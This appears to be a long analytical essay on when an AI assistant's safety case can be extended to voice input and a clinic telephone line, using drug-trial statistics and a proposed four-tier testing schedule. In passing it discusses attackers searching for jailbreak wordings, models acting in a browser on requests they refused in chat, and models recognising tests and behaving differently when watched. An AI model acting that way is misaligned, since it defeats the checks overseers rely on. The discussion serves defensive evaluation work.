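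Running the same tasks repeatedly cannot make up for having too few tasks. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents that must follow set policies, compared two systems on 15 tasks in six sets of runs, with a non-inferiority margin of 0.10 fixed in advance. Four of the six sets failed the non-inferiority test only because their confidence intervals were too wide. The 90 pairs of runs contained little more information than 15 independent pairs would have. Failing the test for this reason gives the developer no grounds for extending the safety case, but it is not evidence of harm.

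### No failures at all

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. On a phone line that takes 500 calls a day, this could still mean an average of about one failure every two days.

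The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for side effects of drugs. If only 90 of the 3,000 test calls came from children, the limit for children is 3/90, or about 3.3%. The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reported no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If an automatic grader catches only half of the assistant's harmful answers, finding no failures in 3,000 test calls limits the true rate to 0.2%, not 0.1%.

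### Counting the old results at a discount

A developer with plenty of text results may want to combine them with a small voice study. Suppose the text assistant failed 10 times in 10,000 trials and the voice assistant 6 times in 1,000. Let *a* be the weight of each text trial, from 0 to 1. The combined estimate for voice is

(10*a* + 6) / (10,000*a* + 1,000)

| Weight of each text trial | Text trials effectively counted | Estimated failure rate for voice |
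|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled fully) | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.35% |
| 0 (ignored) | 0 | 0.6% |

The same data give estimates that differ by a factor of four. This method is Bayesian, which means it combines new data with a "prior", a formal statement of what people believed beforehand. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes the old results as "pseudo-counts" that researchers can discount if they may not fit the new population.

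The developer can work out which weight would change the decision. If the clinic could accept a failure rate of 0.2%, the estimate is low enough only when each text trial counts for at least 0.4 of a voice trial. But if the voice assistant failed at the text rate of 0.1%, only about one in 1,700 studies of 1,000 trials would find six or more failures. The text and voice results conflict, so the developer has little reason to give the text trials that much weight.

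Unlike a fixed weight, a robust mixture prior adjusts for that conflict. It combines two guesses about the voice failure rate. In this example, one guess is that voice behaves like text, with a failure rate around 0.1% and as much certainty as 10,000 trials would give. The other is much vaguer, with a rate around 1% and as much certainty as 100 trials would give. The developer gives each guess a starting weight of 50%, and the voice results then shift weight towards the guess that predicted them better.

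| Voice failures in 1,000 trials | Final weight of "like text" | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 0.12% |
| 6 | 2% | 0.63% |

The protection depends on the vague guess being sensible. If that guess treated every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, six failures would leave the "like text" guess with 52% of the weight, and the estimate would be about 0.41%. This is because the vague guess would put most of its probability on implausible rates such as 50%, so it would predict six failures no better than the text results do. A developer could choose such a guess to hide a poor voice result while appearing to make no assumptions.

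### Belimumab in children

The FDA used a robust mixture prior for belimumab, an antibody treatment for the autoimmune disease lupus. Lupus is rare in children, and the company could enrol only 93 in its trial. *Safety and efficacy of intravenous belimumab in children with systemic lupus erythematosus* explains that the researchers planned no formal hypothesis test because a large enough trial was not feasible.

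FDA's *LEADER 3D*, a series of case studies on rare diseases, reports that 52.8% of the children on belimumab had responded after a year, compared with 43.6% of those on placebo. The odds ratio was 1.5, similar to the 1.5 and 1.8 in the two adult trials, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 3.5, so the children's trial could not show on its own that the drug worked better than placebo.

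At the FDA's request, the company combined the children's results with the adult ones. *Application of Bayesian Statistics to Support Approval of Intravenous Belimumab in Children* (Pottackal, Travis and colleagues, 2019) describes a prior that mixed the adult results with a sceptical assumption that the drug had no effect. The probability that belimumab helps children reached 97.5% if the adult results had a starting weight of at least 55%. FDA reviewers considered that weight reasonable because the disease, the blood levels of the drug and the measure of response were similar in both groups. The agency approved the drug for children in April 2019.

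The conclusion was plausible, but nobody had planned the analysis before the trial. When the reviewers judged a weight of 55% reasonable, they could already see that the conclusion required that weight. The FDA did at least show the result for every weight, which lets critics choose their own. FDA slides list other priors it considered, from no borrowing to a strong prior based on the adult data. The 97.5% is also only the probability of some benefit, which could be smaller than the benefit in adults.

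Another objection is that borrowing makes false positives more likely. If the drug did nothing in children, good adult results would still push the analysis towards approval. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* quotes the reply that strict control of this error makes less sense if earlier data already make it unlikely that the drug has no effect. The reply is fair when there are good independent reasons to think the two groups are alike, as with adults and children with lupus. It is weaker for an AI system's refusals, because it is often unclear whether refusals in text predict refusals in voice.

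In its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, the FDA recommends that companies fix the prior in advance, justify the relevance of the old data, and show that they did not pick only the favourable studies. They should also simulate what happens if the old and new data conflict. The FDA warns that undiscounted adult data would often determine the conclusion of a children's trial regardless of its results, which would defeat the purpose of the paediatric studies that companies plan under ICH guideline E11A. Under the draft guidance, a trial can succeed if there is a high enough probability that the benefit exceeds a chosen minimum. An AI developer could similarly require a 97.5% probability that the failure rate for voice is at most half a percentage point higher than for text.

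### Measuring how similar two models are

Counting rare failures takes many tests. A study could instead measure how similar the two versions' answers are overall. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examine such measures in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on when a modified model differs enough from the original to count as a new one under the EU AI Act.

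Their first approach measures behaviour directly. Testers can give each model a score for several broad abilities and add up the differences. If the original scores 4, 3, 5 and 2 on four abilities and the modified model scores 4, 3.5, 5 and 2.5, the distance between them is 1. Or testers can compare the answers to individual multiple-choice questions, adjusting for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

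Here *c* is the agreement the testers observe and *e* is the agreement they would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If *c* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.6, *κ* is 0.75, where 1 means perfect agreement. The two measures can give different results because a modified model may get different questions right without becoming more able, which changes its answers but not its ability scores.

The second approach uses indicators that are easier to measure, such as the amount of computation or data used in the modification. Regulators would first need experiments to learn how well each indicator predicts a change in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to calculate in advance how far a given amount of further training can change a model.

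Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability scores for deciding whether a general model is new. That makes sense for their purpose, but the scores leave out too much for a safety case. A model that stopped refusing dangerous requests but kept all its abilities would have a distance of zero from the original, and they leave measuring such tendencies to future work. They also treat new tools as a change to the surrounding system rather than to the model, so connecting the assistant to an appointment book would not increase the distance either.

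Even a measure that covers every possible answer says little about rare harms. Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the text version gives answer *y*, and *Q*(*y*) the probability that the voice version does. A common measure of the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P*(*y*) ln(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*))

which is zero if the two versions behave identically. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in mathematics, states that the probability of any kind of answer can differ between the two versions by at most √(*D*/2).

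Suppose *D* is 0.02, so the versions are hard to tell apart. The limit is then √0.01, or 10 percentage points. This is useful for a common event, such as whether the assistant recommends seeing a doctor. But if the text version gives dangerous advice in 0.01% of answers, Pinsker's inequality allows the voice version to do so in up to 10.01%. A more exact calculation for such a rare event lowers that maximum to about 2%, which is still 200 times the original rate. *D* would have to be 0.00000002 or less for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee an increase of at most 0.01 percentage points.

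A small *D* means that the harm could have increased, not that it has. Similarity can still save work, because identical answers to the same prompt are equally safe. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) studied a technique that speeds up a model by letting a smaller one draft its text. In one set of 2,859 comparisons, 2,592 answers were identical with and without the technique. An automatic grader found that only 10 of the other 267 changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Text and voice versions of an assistant will seldom match word for word, so the developer would have to grade nearly all of their answers.

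### Who should choose the margin

Setting the margin means deciding how much additional harm to accept, which can't be determined statistically. If the clinic takes 100,000 calls a year, a margin of half a percentage point allows up to 500 more failures a year. The severity of those failures matters as much as their number, so a margin that is acceptable for booking errors could be far too wide for missed heart attacks.

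The clinic's doctors should therefore set the margin, with a regulator's approval if one oversees the product. The developer can advise on what is feasible but should not have the final say, because a wider margin makes its tests easier to pass and less expensive to run. For example, doubling the margin cuts the number of prompts needed by three quarters.

A margin from another study may not be suitable. The study of speculative decoding used a margin of 3 percentage points, which would let a 1% failure rate rise to 4%. NOR-SWITCH used 15 percentage points, which was too wide to settle the doubts about Crohn's disease.

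As with a change control plan, the doctors should choose the margin before anyone sees the results, because choosing it afterwards would amount to deciding whether to launch.

Reusing the same test can make even a well-chosen margin ineffective. If the voice assistant fails, the developer may retrain it and retest it on the same prompts until a version passes by luck. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a search through 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the margin allowed. Without a correction for the number of attempts, the search ended with the release of a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. With the correction, the rate was 3%. A developer that retrains after a failed test should use new prompts or plan for several attempts from the start.

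### Attackers and untested failures

All these calculations treat the test prompts as a random sample of what users will say, but attackers search for wordings that work. Suppose 1 in 10,000 ways of wording a dangerous request gets past the assistant's refusals. A test of 3,000 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding none of them, in which case the rule of three would correctly put the rate below 0.1%. An attacker who tries 10,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse and share it. For claims about attackers, the developer has to measure how much effort skilled people need to break the safeguards, because the average failure rate over random prompts can be very low even if an attack is easy to find and repeat.

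The calculations also cover only failures that the tests could record. Zhang, Wu and Qian limit their guarantee to the groups and scores that the developer has specified. It doesn't cover later changes in use or groups nobody has thought of. Similarly, a typed test in which the assistant refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests doesn't measure how often it mishears a dose. For that failure *n* is 0, so 3/*n* sets no upper limit on the rate.

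## What to require before a safety case is extended

A developer extending a safety case has to decide which old results to keep before it can work out how many new tests to run. The schedule below is a proposed way to make that decision. No regulator or developer uses it, and nobody has tested it as a whole, but each part comes from a rule or method that someone already applies or recommends.

### The steps

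1. List the claims in the existing safety case, the evidence for each, and what that evidence depends on, such as the model version, the filter or a screen that the user can read. This follows the rule on context in safety case notation.
2. For each claim, argue how similar the reference and target settings are in mechanism, users, hazard and detection. Drug companies make a comparable argument when they extend a medicine from adults to children.
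3. Name the gaps in that argument, including every failure that the old tests could not have recorded. The drug guideline E11A also makes companies review what they do not know.
4. Assign each claim to one of the four tiers described below.
5. Write down the tests, the margins and the results that would stop the release before anyone sees data, as the FDA expects in a predetermined change control plan.
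6. Release the change in stages, which the European Commission's Code of Practice lists as a safety measure.
7. Compare this version and every later one with the last version that passed a full assessment, much as US device makers compare each change with the version that the FDA last cleared.

Developers need a reason to make the first list complete. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for recording evidence about AI systems, provides one by requiring a retest of any result with no listed dependencies after any change larger than a patch. An incomplete list then creates work for the developer instead of saving it.

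In the second step, mechanism means how a request reaches the model and what then prevents harm. The comparison of users covers their age, health, language and skill, and the comparison of hazards covers how a failure would affect those users. Detection means whether testing and monitoring would reveal a failure. Health Canada applied a similar standard to infliximab when it asked for a trial in a disease where a difference between the two infliximab products would show.

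### Four tiers

| Tier | When it applies | What the developer produces | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documented argument only | There is no gap, or existing measurements close it | A written argument that includes those measurements | The European test for "similarly safe or safer" models |
| 2. Matched bridging test | The old tests can record the failure, but its rate may have changed | The same requests in both settings, with a non-inferiority margin | Bridging studies of drugs in a new region |
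| 3. Partial reassessment | Some failures could not have appeared in the old tests, or a mistake would be very costly | A bridging test for the old failures, and separate tests for the new ones | Separate safety studies of drugs in children |
| 4. New safety case | The purpose is new, or most of the hazards are | A fresh list of hazards and a new argument, which old claims can support | A "new intended use" in US device law |

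Each tier applies to a single claim rather than the whole product, so the schedule is less blunt than the US device rule on new safety questions. If one claim reaches tier 4, the target setting needs a new safety case, but that case can still include the other claims with the evidence their own tiers require.

The next table gives the default tier for each kind of change and claim.

| Change | Capability claim | Behaviour claim | Safeguard claim |
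|---|---|---|---|
| New input modality | 1 for speech, 2 for pictures. A spoken question conveys little that a typed one cannot, but a photograph of equipment may. | 2. Models refused plainly worded requests about as often in speech as in text, but much less often with pictures. | 2. The filter may now depend on a transcript, which the developer can test with old harmful exchanges. |
| New output modality | 1. Reading an answer aloud adds no knowledge. | 2. The same words may affect people differently when they hear them. | 2. The filter has to catch the old harms in a new form. |
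| New tools or autonomy | 2. Tools may supply a skill that the model lacked, and the old tasks can reveal this. | 3. Models have carried out instructions in a browser that they refused in chat, and actions can fail in new ways. | 3. Monitors have to judge actions as well as words. |
| New users or purpose | 1. The model is the same, and expert testers have already tried harder than most users will. | 2 for new users, 4 for a new purpose. Translated requests can measure refusals in Telugu, but they cannot reveal a missed emergency. | 2. The filter may miss the new users' wording. |

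If several changes happen at once, the highest default applies, and the developer also has to consider their combined effect. AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices* describes the same rule for medical devices, whose makers should assess multiple changes both separately and together.

A claim can also drop to a lower tier. For example, adding tools leaves no gap if the model already had equivalent tools in the developer's original capability tests. The Code calls for developers to test with tools and surrounding software that match what they plan for the model, or what they know people use with similar models.

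### What moves a claim up a tier

A claim moves up one tier if the potential harm is severe or irreversible. The developer should judge severity before taking its safeguards into account, as Srivastava does. Otherwise, it could use an untested filter as a reason to test less.

A harm that could not occur in the reference setting, such as imitating a relative's voice, needs at least tier 3 because there is no old result to match.

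Signs that the model recognises tests also raise the tier, because a matched test may then show only that two versions behave equally well when a situation looks like a test. In that case, the developer should also compare the versions on recorded conversations and a sample of real use.

New tools raise the tier of any other change that comes with them, because they can turn bad advice into a bad action. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly suggests targeted tests after minor changes, but possibly re-evaluating the whole system if its body, its physical authority or people's exposure to hazards changes.

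These conditions matter only where the similarity argument leaves a gap. Taking calls from a clinic's patients does not make an unchanged model better at biology, so the clinic does not need to repeat the biological weapons test, however severe that harm would be. A claim that meets several conditions still moves up only one tier, unless it concerns a harm that was absent from the reference setting. Such a claim has to reach tier 3.

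### Adding voice to the app

The developer of the text assistant first adds speech input and output to its app, keeping the same users, purpose and tools. The claim about biological weapons starts at tier 1, but the developer has retrained the model for speech and has not yet measured what it can now do. Because the missing measurements concern a severe harm, the claim moves to tier 2. The other three claims start at tier 2 and move to tier 3 for the same reason.

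| Claim | Old evidence that survives | New tests | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon (tier 2) | Expert tests of the text version | 1,200 biology questions, typed and spoken | The 95% interval for the voice version's gain extends above 3 points |
| Refuses dangerous requests (tier 3) | The requests and the 1% failure rate in text | 4,200 requests, typed and spoken; ten skilled attackers for a week each | The interval for extra failures extends above 0.5 points, or an attack works repeatedly in speech but not in text |
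| Responds safely to people in distress (tier 3) | The scenarios and the 2% failure rate in text | 2,100 conversations, typed and spoken; 630 recordings each of children's voices, slurred speech and crying | The interval extends above 1 point, or any of the three sets has more than two failures |
| The filter catches harmful exchanges (tier 3) | The filter's rules and its 5% miss rate in text | 1,300 harmful exchanges read aloud, some with background noise | The interval for extra misses extends above 2 points, or users hear the harmful part before the filter acts |

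The failure rates and margins are illustrative. The sample sizes for the matched tests come from the formula for matched prompts, with the assumption that half of the failures in text also occur in speech. For the biology questions, the assumption is that on 10% of the questions, exactly one of the two versions answers correctly. In each case, the developer compares the new voice version with the old text version, which it has kept runnable.

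The recordings have no typed equivalent, so they need an absolute limit on the failure rate instead of a margin. Under the rule of three, 300 recordings with no failures would be enough to show that the failure rate is below 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would fail that test about a quarter of the time. With 630 recordings and up to two failures allowed, the same model passes 97% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 1% passes about 5% of the time.

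Current models would probably fail on children's voices, as even Gemini 3 Pro did in most cases. The developer could retrain the model or offer speech only on adults' accounts, but children also use their parents' phones. At least some of the distress conversations should come from users who agreed to share them, because GPT-Live-1's improvement on mental health appeared with synthetic speech but not with recordings of users.

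The attackers test how much effort people need to get past the model's safeguards, which random requests cannot show. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends estimating this effort, then using a risk model to estimate how far it deters real misuse. It also suggests continuing to test after release, for example by paying people who report new attacks. Ten attackers are too few to measure a small change in effort, but they have a fair chance of finding a method that works only in speech.

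### Moving to the clinic's telephone line

The clinic then puts the voice assistant on its telephone line and connects it to the appointment book. The purpose is new, so the behaviour claims go to tier 4 and the clinic needs its own safety case. The developer can supply parts of it, but only the clinic knows its callers, nurses and procedures.

The capability claim about biological weapons carries over at tier 1. The refusal results carry over as supporting evidence, subject to a matched test over telephone lines. The filter needs partial reassessment because its written safety messages are useless to callers without a screen. The distress results are only a starting estimate because the clinic may receive more calls from people in acute distress.

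*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two sound studies may not support a combined conclusion, because one study's conclusion may not be the next study's starting point. The systems, people, conditions, outcomes and periods must all match, or someone must supply evidence that accounts for the differences. The developer's study might show that speech is as safe as text for adults who use a good microphone and can read a transcript. A clinic cannot assume from this that speech is also as safe as text for a child on a poor connection.

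Even when the studies match, their margins add up. If speech is allowed to add up to 0.5 percentage points to the text version's 1% failure rate, and the telephone another 0.5, the final rate could reach 2% although both tests passed. The clinic's refusal test should therefore compare telephone answers with those of the original text version.

| Hazard on the telephone line | Test before any patient uses it | Result that stops the release |
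|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses an emergency | 630 calls in which members of the public act out cases written by doctors | More than two missed emergencies |
| It mishears a dose or a date of birth | The same 630 calls, each of which includes both | More than two errors that the assistant does not correct |
| It changes the wrong appointment | 3,000 automated attempts to make it exceed its permissions | Any attempt that succeeds |
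| It reveals another patient's details | 3,000 automated requests for records that the caller may not see | Any disclosure |
| It answers a dangerous request | 4,200 requests, spoken by telephone and typed to the original version | The interval for extra failures extends above 0.5 points |

People should play the patients because simulated patients in the study by Bean and colleagues did better than real participants. The assistant may well fail the emergency test, since ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. If it fails, the clinic could limit the assistant to booking appointments and have it transfer the call to a nurse whenever a caller mentions a symptom. The clinic would still have to test whether the assistant makes those transfers.

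The appointment software, not the model, should enforce the limits on what the assistant can change. Srivastava counts such a control as protection only when there is evidence that it works. In a hypothetical example of an assistant that issues refunds, a check on large refunds blocks all 60 forced attempts, but the upper limit on its failure rate is still 6%. Automated attempts are easy to run, so the clinic can run 3,000.

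Passing the emergency test would justify only a cautious start. If 10,000 of the clinic's 100,000 yearly calls are emergencies, a 1% miss rate means 100 missed emergencies a year. In the first stage, a nurse should therefore listen to every call and be ready to take over. Sending only 5% of calls to the assistant would put fewer people at risk, but it would not protect the callers in that 5%. Srivastava makes the same point about limits on scale in general.

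The nurse could stop listening to every call after 3,000 emergencies with none missed, which would put the miss rate below about 0.1%. That takes roughly 30,000 calls, or three and a half months if the assistant answers every call. Clinics with the same assistant and similar callers could pool their results to reach 3,000 emergencies sooner.

The emergency claim has no text version to compare against, but the clinic can have the same people call its current receptionists. If the receptionists miss 5% of emergencies, an assistant that misses 1% would be an improvement, and the clinic's doctors might reasonably accept a looser limit. Without that comparison, they could reject a system that would have saved lives. They should still set an absolute limit, because the assistant could do as well as the receptionists and still be unsafe.

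### Cost for small developers

The voice tests require about 10,700 spoken answers. If a person spends two minutes grading each one, that takes about 360 hours. Ten attackers working for a week add another 400 hours, which brings the total to nearly five person-months. Outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case, so a large company could manage this schedule, but it would be a serious burden for a start-up with five employees.

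Automatic graders can do most of the grading if people check a sample in each new modality. Many small developers build on another company's model and could reuse its voice tests if that company shares the results and the conditions match. An independent body could maintain shared collections of test requests and keep them secret so that nobody trains a model on them. The attackers would need to test later releases only if the model or its safeguards had changed substantially.

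The Code lets small companies write less detailed reports, and the AI Office may help them with outside evaluation and monitoring. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under its safety chapter. It is reasonable to ask small companies for less paperwork but not for smaller tests, because bad advice harms a caller just as much whatever the size of the company. A small developer that cannot afford the tests can offer a narrower product.

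### Gaming the similarity argument

A developer could describe a hazard so broadly that nothing looks new, or split one large change into several small ones. It could also point to a product's design instead of measuring what the product does. Reynolds gives the example of companies that advertised legal research tools as free of invented answers because the tools looked up their sources. A later evaluation found such errors in more than 17% of queries.

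The fixed reference prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. The best protection against gaps in the list of hazards is a reviewer who writes an independent list before reading the developer's. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this order because reviewers who start with the developer's analysis may adopt its blind spots. The reviewer then asks whether the old tests could have recorded each hazard.

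If the reviewer and the developer disagree about a tier, the higher one should apply until they agree. Some reviewers will still be too lenient, especially if the developer chooses and pays them. Publishing the similarity argument would let others find mistakes. If the evidence must stay confidential, the developer can at least state that it exists, explain what it supports and show it to trusted reviewers.

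### Uses that the developer did not foresee

No developer can test every use of a general assistant, and the schedule does not require this. The organisation that gives the assistant a new purpose should write the new safety case, since it knows the purpose. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach when a company gives a general system a high-risk purpose.

That organisation can do this only if the developer tells it what the old evidence covers. The developer should publish the reference setting for each claim, the excluded uses, and separate failure rates for different groups of users, because a clinic with many distressed callers cannot estimate its own failure rate from an average. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, already prompts test designers to state when others can reuse an evaluation on a new system and when it needs redesign.

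Customers also need to know when the developer changes the model. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build on models that someone else can update without notice. The developer should offer a version that stays fixed for a stated period and warn customers before withdrawing it.

Some customers will ignore all of this, just as some doctors prescribe drugs for uses that lack good evidence. The developer can look for signs of such uses in its records, as far as privacy rules allow, and restrict the most dangerous ones. But it cannot monitor a model that people have downloaded, so it should test for a wider range of uses before it releases the weights.

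### Who decides

The developer should propose the tier, because it knows the system best, but the team that wants to launch the product should not approve it. For tiers 1 and 2, a separate safety team within the company could decide and publish its reasons. Tier 3 should require an outside reviewer, at least for the list of hazards and the stopping results. For severe harms, Srivastava similarly wants an approver who is independent of both the evaluation and the business, and some evidence from outside the team that built the system.

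At tier 4, the organisation responsible for the new use should decide, with a regulator's approval where the law requires it. The clinic's doctors would set the limit on missed emergencies, and a device regulator would have a say if the assistant counts as a medical device. For many other uses, no regulator has clear authority, so a company's own managers would make the final decision. The schedule could make that decision easier to criticise, but it could not be used to overrule it.

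### Comparison with existing rules and templates

The Code already requires much of this for large-scale risks. Developers that follow it must reassess a model if a material change in its tools or uses undermines the case for safety, and must use tests that predict well enough how the model behaves outside the test environment. But the Code applies to general-purpose models, not to finished systems such as a clinic's telephone line. Its shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models takes known differences in behaviour and safeguards into account, but the only tests it names are benchmarks of ability. The schedule adds measurements of behaviour and covers harm to individual callers.

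METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, follows the Code closely. It adds known deployment differences to the comparison with a reference model and calls for quick tests before a model receives new tools. It does not set margins for a change of modality or purpose.

Companies' own policies can require reassessment in fewer cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that reassesses later versions of a model only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The paper criticizes this policy because a sudden jump in ability may outpace the developer's safeguards before anyone notices. The policy would also not require reassessment for the clinic, where the same model has new users and a new purpose.

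Lee and colleagues' template for updated systems accepts an update if it causes no statistically significant decline against the previous version or an alternative system. A developer could pass by running a test too small to detect a decline, and small losses could build up from one version to the next. Another of their templates uses a non-inferiority margin, but for systems with no agreed safety standard. The schedule applies that margin to updates and compares each one with a fixed reference.

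Lee and colleagues also illustrate reasoning by analogy with a new diagnostic tool that shares its core safety features with one already in hospitals. The argument is that the new tool is safe because "only the interface has changed". Speech is also a change of interface, but doses can be misheard and callers cannot reread an answer. They warn that such analogies need careful justification. The schedule specifies four points of similarity that the developer must address.

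Simulated tests need the same scrutiny. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a review of closed environments for testing AI, finds related guidance but no main standard for the evidence that would show whether simulated results carry over to real use.

Srivastava's framework is the closest to the schedule. It sorts changes by size and by how strongly a result depends on the changed part. A minor change to a critical part calls for a retest, and a major one makes the result invalid. This sensibly avoids repeating every test, but it leaves organisations to set their own limit on accumulated small changes. The schedule sorts claims by kind instead, because the same change can leave a capability claim intact and undermine a behaviour claim.

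As with Srivastava's framework, there is no evidence that the schedule leads to better decisions. Its default tiers are the least certain part. Researchers could test them on models with published results in both text and speech by assigning tiers from the text results alone, then checking where safety declined in speech. If it declined as much for tier 1 claims as for tier 3 claims, the defaults would need to change.
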